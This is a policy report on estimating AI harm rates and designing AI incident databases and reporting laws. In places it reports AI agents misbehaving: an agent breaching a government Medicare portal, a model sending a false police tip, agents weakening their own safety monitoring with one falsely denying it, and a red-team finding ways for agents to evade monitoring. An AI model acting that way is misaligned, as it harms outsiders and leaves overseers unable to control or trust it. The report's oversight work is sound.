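Reporting delays cause a similar problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports an average delay of 170 days for AIID's automated-vehicle incidents. The search program that Mengesha and colleagues use waits three months after a period ends before counting its incidents. If other incidents also take about 170 days to be reported, the count for the later of two periods will usually be less complete.

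An analyst who can't assume a constant reporting fraction can still give a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. In the version of the example above with 50 reports in the first year and 60 in the second, if the analyst knows only that between 4% and 8% of harms were reported in each year, the true rate could have fallen by as much as 70% or risen by as much as 20%.

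### Company logs

A better estimate needs data that doesn't depend on someone reporting a harm. Chatbot companies have the most complete data, because their logs can include conversations that no journalist or doctor hears about. But so far they have mostly published results of their own choosing. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, again on internal tests of challenging cases. OpenAI gave no new figure for how often ChatGPT responds badly in everyday use or how many users have such conversations, so anyone extending the comparison to 2026 would have to reuse the old 0.15%.

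OpenAI lets researchers download data on how people use ChatGPT, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. These data could improve the denominator of a harm rate, but they don't include counts of harms.

Outsiders could check a company's rate by reading a random sample of conversations. If clinicians read 1,000 that the company's filter had flagged and judged 80 of the responses poor, the estimated rate would be 8%, with a 95% range of about 6.5% to 10%. They would also need to read conversations that the filter had not flagged. If they read 10,000 of those and found no poor response to a suicidal user, the 95% upper limit, by the rule of three, would still be 30,000 missed cases per 100 million conversations. Repeating the audit each year with the same instructions and some of the same conversations would show whether the raters had become stricter. OpenAI's own measurements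 can't yet be relied on to show change over time, since the company warns that future ones may not be comparable with past ones.

Such an audit would require strong privacy protection, because these conversations are among the most private people have. It would also cover only the chat, so it could measure poor responses but not what happened to the user afterwards.

### Population surveys

Surveys can ask people directly what happened to them. The charity Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 9% of people who had used chatbots for such support said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as delusions. But 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis, a benefit that no incident database would record. The Independent reports that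 the poll covered 2,000 people, 37% of whom had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, so the 9% represents about 67 people.

These survey rates measure harm against a clear denominator, which most AI statistics lack. But they rely on people's beliefs about their own minds and have no comparison group. Someone who was already becoming suicidal might turn to a chatbot and later blame it, and someone with a delusion might not recognize it. The surveys also exclude anyone who died. Careless answers can inflate estimates of rare harms. If one respondent in 100 ticks the wrong box, a harm that affects one person in 1,000 will look about ten times as common as it is.

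Even estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for support vary greatly between surveys. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists studies of US adults with results from 24% to 49%, and a review with estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users. Comparing results from different surveys could therefore suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

Repeating the same survey works better. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier, when the survey's wording was slightly different. This is good evidence that exposure grew among young people, but the survey didn't ask about harm.

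### Health records

Two recent studies searched doctors' notes, which add a professional's judgment, for patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed. The Danish study found 38, about 0.07% of the patients treated by one region's psychiatric services, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The harms included worsened delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

The other study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, covers a medical center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then separated harmful chatbot use from harmless use, such as looking up recipes, and from delusions about AI in patients with no record of using it. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with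 chatbot use, out of 215,712 who had received mental health care (0.013%). Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its closeness to the 0.01% is a coincidence, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, not a share of messages. OpenAI's figures also include people whose symptoms had nothing to do with a chatbot.

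Both studies probably miss most cases, because they count a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. The denominators are also too large because they include patients who never used a chatbot. If a quarter of the Tennessee patients used one, the rate among users would be four times as high. These problems explain part of the gap between 0.013% here and 11% in the British poll, and differences in the people studied and the definitions used explain the rest.

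The reporting fraction is also changing. The Danish team found more notes about harmful chatbot use over time, but its leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Aarhus University that part of the increase was probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The bias would therefore not cancel in a trend calculated from these notes.

Even so, far more cases can be found in records than in news reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* searched for news articles published since November 2022 and found 71, which described only 36 separate cases. Records from a single Danish region contained 38, although the two studies defined cases differently.

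Neither hospital study had access to the patients' chats. Bergson and colleagues want future studies to include them, and the strongest design would link chat logs to medical records for patients who agree to share both. Researchers could then measure chatbot use from the logs and harm from the records, and check whether heavy use came before the symptoms. They would also need to compare these patients with similar patients who didn't use chatbots. At the Danish rate, researchers would need about 140,000 patients to find 100 cases, but routinely asking every patient about chatbots would probably uncover more cases and allow a smaller study.

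## Designing an AI incident database

The hospital researchers in Denmark and Tennessee had to find cases in notes doctors had written for other purposes, but anyone starting a new AI incident database can set its rules before the first report arrives. Two events in 2026 illustrate what those rules would have to handle.

In June, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's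 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

### Purpose

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American fields, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

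- the goal, which is either to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights
- how far events must have gone, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

Few systems achieve both goals, because people who expect a fine tend to say less. A third goal, calculating a harm rate, requires a measure of exposure, which none of the seven choices covers.

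One database can serve both learning and counting if every case has a short coded record and a separate narrative for engineers. Counting adds work because engineers can learn from a few instructive cases, but a count has to include every case. A different agency should decide on penalties for the harm itself, as in aviation, where the NTSB investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules.

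### Case definition

Companies exploit vague definitions. Wei and Heim write that when NHTSA asked carmakers for documents about safety defects, some replied that the problems had nothing to do with safety, and one of them later recalled its cars for the same problems. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

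A definition should therefore name outcomes and actions that an outsider could check. For AI agents, it could cover any unauthorized action on someone else's computer system, as well as any death, injury or financial loss to which the agent allegedly contributed. This definition would include both of the 2026 events.

The database should also cover tests that reach real systems. The false tip came from Anthropic's evaluations or internal use, but it went to a real police website. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. Tests that stay inside a sealed environment can go in a separate file.

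The database can accept near misses, give them their own outcome code and publish them separately. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Leaving out the harmless incidents would discard most of the lessons, but a single total that included them would mainly reflect how willing staff were to report them.

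### Who reports, and to whom

A government website for complaints would miss most of the problems users have. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Companies that sell AI services would therefore need to be required to pass complaints on.

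Agents create a different problem because their victims may not know that an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip but probably had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI. Only the developer had the logs, so a database that relied on victims or reporters would have been unlikely to find the case.

Adding more sources makes the record more complete. About 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, according to an estimate in Wei and Heim's review. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The disadvantage is more paperwork, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single contact point would reduce this burden. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of everything from chemical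 spills to railroad accidents and forwards them to the right agency.

### Trigger and deadline

A company should have to report an incident when it learns that its system may have been involved, before anyone has worked out the cause. The AI Act only partly follows this principle. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, it is ten days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. When no one has died, a company that doubts its system's role has more room to delay. The first report may be incomplete, which makes short deadlines easier to meet.

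No deadline that runs from awareness can make a company look for incidents. Suppose that two companies' agents each break into someone else's system:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Days from event to detection | 2 | 58 |
| Days from detection to report | 20 | 2 |
| Days before the authority knows | 22 | 60 |
| Meets a 15-day deadline | No | Yes |

Company A breaks the rule even though it reports to the authority 38 days sooner. The record therefore needs separate dates for the event, its detection, the report to the authority and the notice to those affected. With those dates, the Philadelphia police could tell how much of their two-month wait came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

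The rules could also set a time limit for detection, for example by requiring companies to check the logs of every agent with live internet access within a week. This would take computing power and staff time, and would raise privacy problems if the agents worked for customers.

### Required fields

Incidents are harder to find when a database leaves out a basic code. In the robot studies, for example, Layne had to search narratives for words like "cobot". A record for AI incidents could have ten fields. The right-hand column shows what a clerk could enter for the false police tip, using the facts given above.

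| Field | Fixed codes | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | One per event, however many reports arrive | 1 |
| Rule version | The case definition in use on the event date | 1 |
| System type | 1 robot, 2 vehicle, 3 chatbot, 4 agent, 5 decision tool, 6 media generator | 4 |
| Version | Model, exact build, and the software that connects it to other systems | Claude Haiku 4.5; rest empty |
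| Level of autonomy | 0 only advises, 1 acts after approval, 2 acts under supervision, 3 acts alone | Empty |
| State at the time | 0 off, 1 on, 9 unknown; then T test, I internal use, P public use | 1; T or I |
| Dates | Event, detection, report to authority, notice to those affected | July 2026; rest empty |
| Worst outcome | 0 no known harm, 1 loss of money, data or property, 2 loss of a right or benefit, 3 injury, 4 serious injury, 5 death | 0 |
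| Confidence in causation | 0 ruled out, 1 alleged, 2 probable, 3 established, 9 not determined; then who judged it | 3, company |
| Exposure entry | Link to a separate exposure file | Empty |

Five fields are complete, three are partly filled and two are empty. The level of autonomy is missing, and it matters because a tip that an employee had approved would be a different kind of failure from one that the model sent on its own. An engineer would need the exact build to check whether a later update fixed the problem. Anthropic could presumably fill most of the gaps from its logs.

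The causation code records confidence that the system's action led to the event, so "established" fits the false tip even though no harm followed. For a death after chatbot use, the code might stay at "alleged" for years. The record should keep each earlier entry when the code changes, so readers can see who changed it and when.

### Exposure data

Exposure belongs in a separate file because most of it accrues when there is no incident to report. Each month, a company would enter the number of tasks its agents carried out, broken down by model version, setting and whether the agents had live internet access. If Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 50,000 tasks with live access in July, one false tip would be a rate of 20 per million tasks. If it carried out only 500, the rate would be 2,000 per million.

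Companies may object that these figures reveal how fast their business is growing. The authority could keep the exact numbers confidential and publish rates, or totals that combine several companies. The developer of a model that anyone can download usually can't know how much people use it, so the file should mark exposure as unknown instead of substituting the number of downloads.

The EU requires some companies to gather data after a product's release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 of the AI Act nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyze the data. One standard exposure file would let regulators compare companies without agreeing on every detail of the analysis.

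### Confidentiality, and the example of aviation

People who want more candid reports often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the FAA and, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots or airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity from each report, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that had not appeared in any other source.

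Some of this could work for AI. An agency with no power to punish could receive reports from employees, remove names and share the lessons. Fear of legal trouble seems to discourage reports. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits, although they may not act as they said.

But the same design failed on the railroads. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them too, and only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has almost none. AI also causes harm in many industries at once, so no single group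 of professionals would know about most of the harm.

Confidentiality also can't encourage people to report events that no human saw. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but an AI agent can send a false tip while nobody is watching. Even two million voluntary reports can't establish an incident rate, because the fraction of incidents that get reported is unknown.

Companies that must file reports should be able to keep particular fields confidential, but not whole narratives. Readers lose a lot of information when narratives are withheld, as Tesla's were. A company could seal a technical detail for a fixed period, such as a year, and would have to give a new reason to extend that period.

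### Duplicates and audit

The database should keep all reports of an event and link them under one event number, because deleting duplicates would lose information. In the FAA's wildlife records, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Linked duplicates also provide the overlap needed for a capture-recapture estimate.

Linking reports takes a lot of work when different laws require them to go to different authorities. Under Article 73, for example, the maker of an AI medical device reports only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authorities, because other rules already cover injuries and deaths. A count based only on reports to the AI authorities would therefore miss deaths caused by those devices.

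OpenAI's disclosures show why someone needs to audit the record. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June. These are only the cases that OpenAI detected and chose to publish, and it may have searched some months more thoroughly than others, so the count doesn't show that the agents behaved worse in May and June.

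METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and error, when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. If OpenAI finds more incidents in 2027, better monitoring may be the reason.

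If only incidents in tasks with live internet access can affect outsiders, an auditor who reads a random sample of the unflagged logs should concentrate on those tasks. Suppose a company ran a million agent tasks, 20,000 of them with live access. If the auditor read 1,000 logs drawn from all the tasks and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the upper limit on missed incidents at about 3,000. If the 1,000 logs all came from tasks with live access, the limit for that group would be about 60.

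### Publication and rule changes

The coded records should be public, with names and sealed fields removed. Some details would help attackers, such as a message that makes an agent hand over passwords, so the authority should delay publishing them until developers have had time to respond. Wei and Heim warn that failures in AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove than conventional security flaws, which a company can often patch. A delay that lasts until the flaw is completely gone might therefore never end, so a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, would be safer.

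The rules for counting events will have to change as new systems appear, and NHTSA's crash files show how a new threshold can look like an improvement in safety. Staff should therefore record which version of the rules applied to each event. For the first few months after a change, they should classify each event under both versions. If the old rules would have counted 400 events and the new ones count 300, an analyst can multiply older totals by 0.75 for a rough comparison, preferably using a separate ratio for each level of severity. This doubles part of the coding work during the overlap. It also works only if companies keep reporting the events that the new rules exclude until the overlap ends.

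### What current laws and proposals require

The AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report to national authorities. In both, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

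California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary list of 29 items to record, which governments can adapt. H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would set up voluntary reporting.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | OECD framework | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
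| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force on paper | In force | Starts in 2027 | Published | Bill |
| Compulsory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | None | None |
| Covers events without harm | No | No | A few | A few | Yes | Yes, as "flaws" |
| Standard fields | Template | Draft template | Short list | Short list | 29 items | Not yet written |
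| Requires exposure data | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Publishes each report | No | No | No | No | No | Undecided |

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. Lawyers have described the effect on incident reporting differently. Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional agreement, listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers planned to delay. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stresses that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter.

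Both descriptions make sense because Article 73 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates.

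The regulation also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to the part of the Act's product list that already included cars. Most of the Act's duties don't apply directly to products in that part, so Article 73 probably won't cover industrial robots or cars, the two kinds of machine with the longest injury records.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* explains that the draft clarifies what makes an incident "serious" and how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version had not appeared by July 2026, although the Commission had issued a separate template for general-purpose models in November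 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues criticize the EU for sending reports to different bodies with no duty to combine or publish them. This is slightly too harsh, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately. The Commission could therefore build a combined database without a new law, though it has no duty to build one or publish it.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may also review reports from the public, according to the text of the state's law published by Counsel Stack. If enough people send them, the public reports could serve as a second list for estimating missed cases. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three states' laws cover.

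Representative Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on June 18, 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved by House committees that summer had reached the floor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a revised text of the bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set up a national database of AI flaws. A flaw is a condition or behavior that allows a system to break a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is harmed. For incidents, the agency would only have to bring people together to consider a voluntary process and judge whether it would be worth the cost. A count of flaws would help engineers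 but couldn't replace a count of incidents, since one flaw may lead to no incidents or to thousands.

Probably none of the laws in force would have required anyone to report the false tip or the Medicare breach. Nobody is known to have suffered the kind of harm the EU's definition requires, and California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a third case that comes closer, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring and one of them then falsely denied it. California's law covers models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

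### Whether reporting should be compulsory

*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why companies have shared so few incidents in the eight years since work on AIID began. People suing for damages must first establish that they were harmed, and a company that keeps an honest record of harms may have to give it to them. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to record them. The legal risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

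McGregor advises each company to collect incidents internally and have its lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't add to the company's liability. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because they have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades and companies accept this practice. Governments could move on to other harms once they had the staff and experience. McGregor supports H.R. 9333 partly because it begins with definitions and voluntary reports.

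This account of the politics is realistic, but following the advice would leave outsiders with little to count. An engineering requirement that agents must not submit forms to police websites doesn't show whether agents have done so once or 1,000 times. McGregor also tells company lawyers that incident reports are the best support for the claim that AI is getting safer. Waymo can make that argument about its cars only because it publishes its mileage as well as its crashes.

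Starting with security also leaves out conversations that encourage self-harm, unfair decisions about benefits and most injuries. The boundary between safety and security is unclear too. Wei and Heim define safety as protecting people from AI systems and security as protecting AI systems from people. By these definitions, the Medicare breach was a safety incident, although the Australian government would surely call it a security breach. A government that took McGregor's advice would have to specify that security incidents include those in which an AI system is the intruder as well as those in which it is the target.

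Others in Washington want to make reporting compulsory. Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report dangerous model behavior and security failures to the Secretary of Commerce. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers would have seven days to report and could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offense. The bill would protect the reports from public disclosure, which might make companies more candid but would also stop outsiders from checking the count.

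The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a wider range of events. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the act's four triggers require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), deception of the developer to undermine its controls, and loss of control. The post interprets loss of control as including any model that breaks out of its test environment, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. If that reading is right, the act would probably have covered some of the 2026 agent incidents.

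Wei and Heim's review offers some evidence that mandatory reporting works. Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in the main US database for problems with drugs and medical devices because the law requires them to. A study in the review found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. NHTSA's crash order is a closer precedent, since carmakers and robotaxi companies must report crashes even though injured people can sue them.

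But mandatory reporting can also lead companies to keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research which found that firms sometimes do this deliberately when they fear that their reports will appear in a lawsuit. A reporting law therefore needs to set a minimum period for keeping logs. Under a related safeguard in Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

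Wei and Heim favor neither a purely compulsory nor a purely voluntary system. They note that compulsory systems tend to cover severe harm, while voluntary ones can collect near misses. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub that would accept reports of both harms and hazards, as the OECD defines them.

A mixed system seems best for AI too. Developers would have to report deaths, serious injuries and any unauthorized action on someone else's system, and could report other near misses in confidence to an agency that can't fine them. To deal with McGregor's objection, the law could bar lawyers from using a report as evidence of fault, as it already does with NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Plaintiffs could still demand the underlying logs, so they would lose only the company's own summary of what happened. Some companies would still write as little as they could,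 but the auditor's random sample of logs would help catch them.
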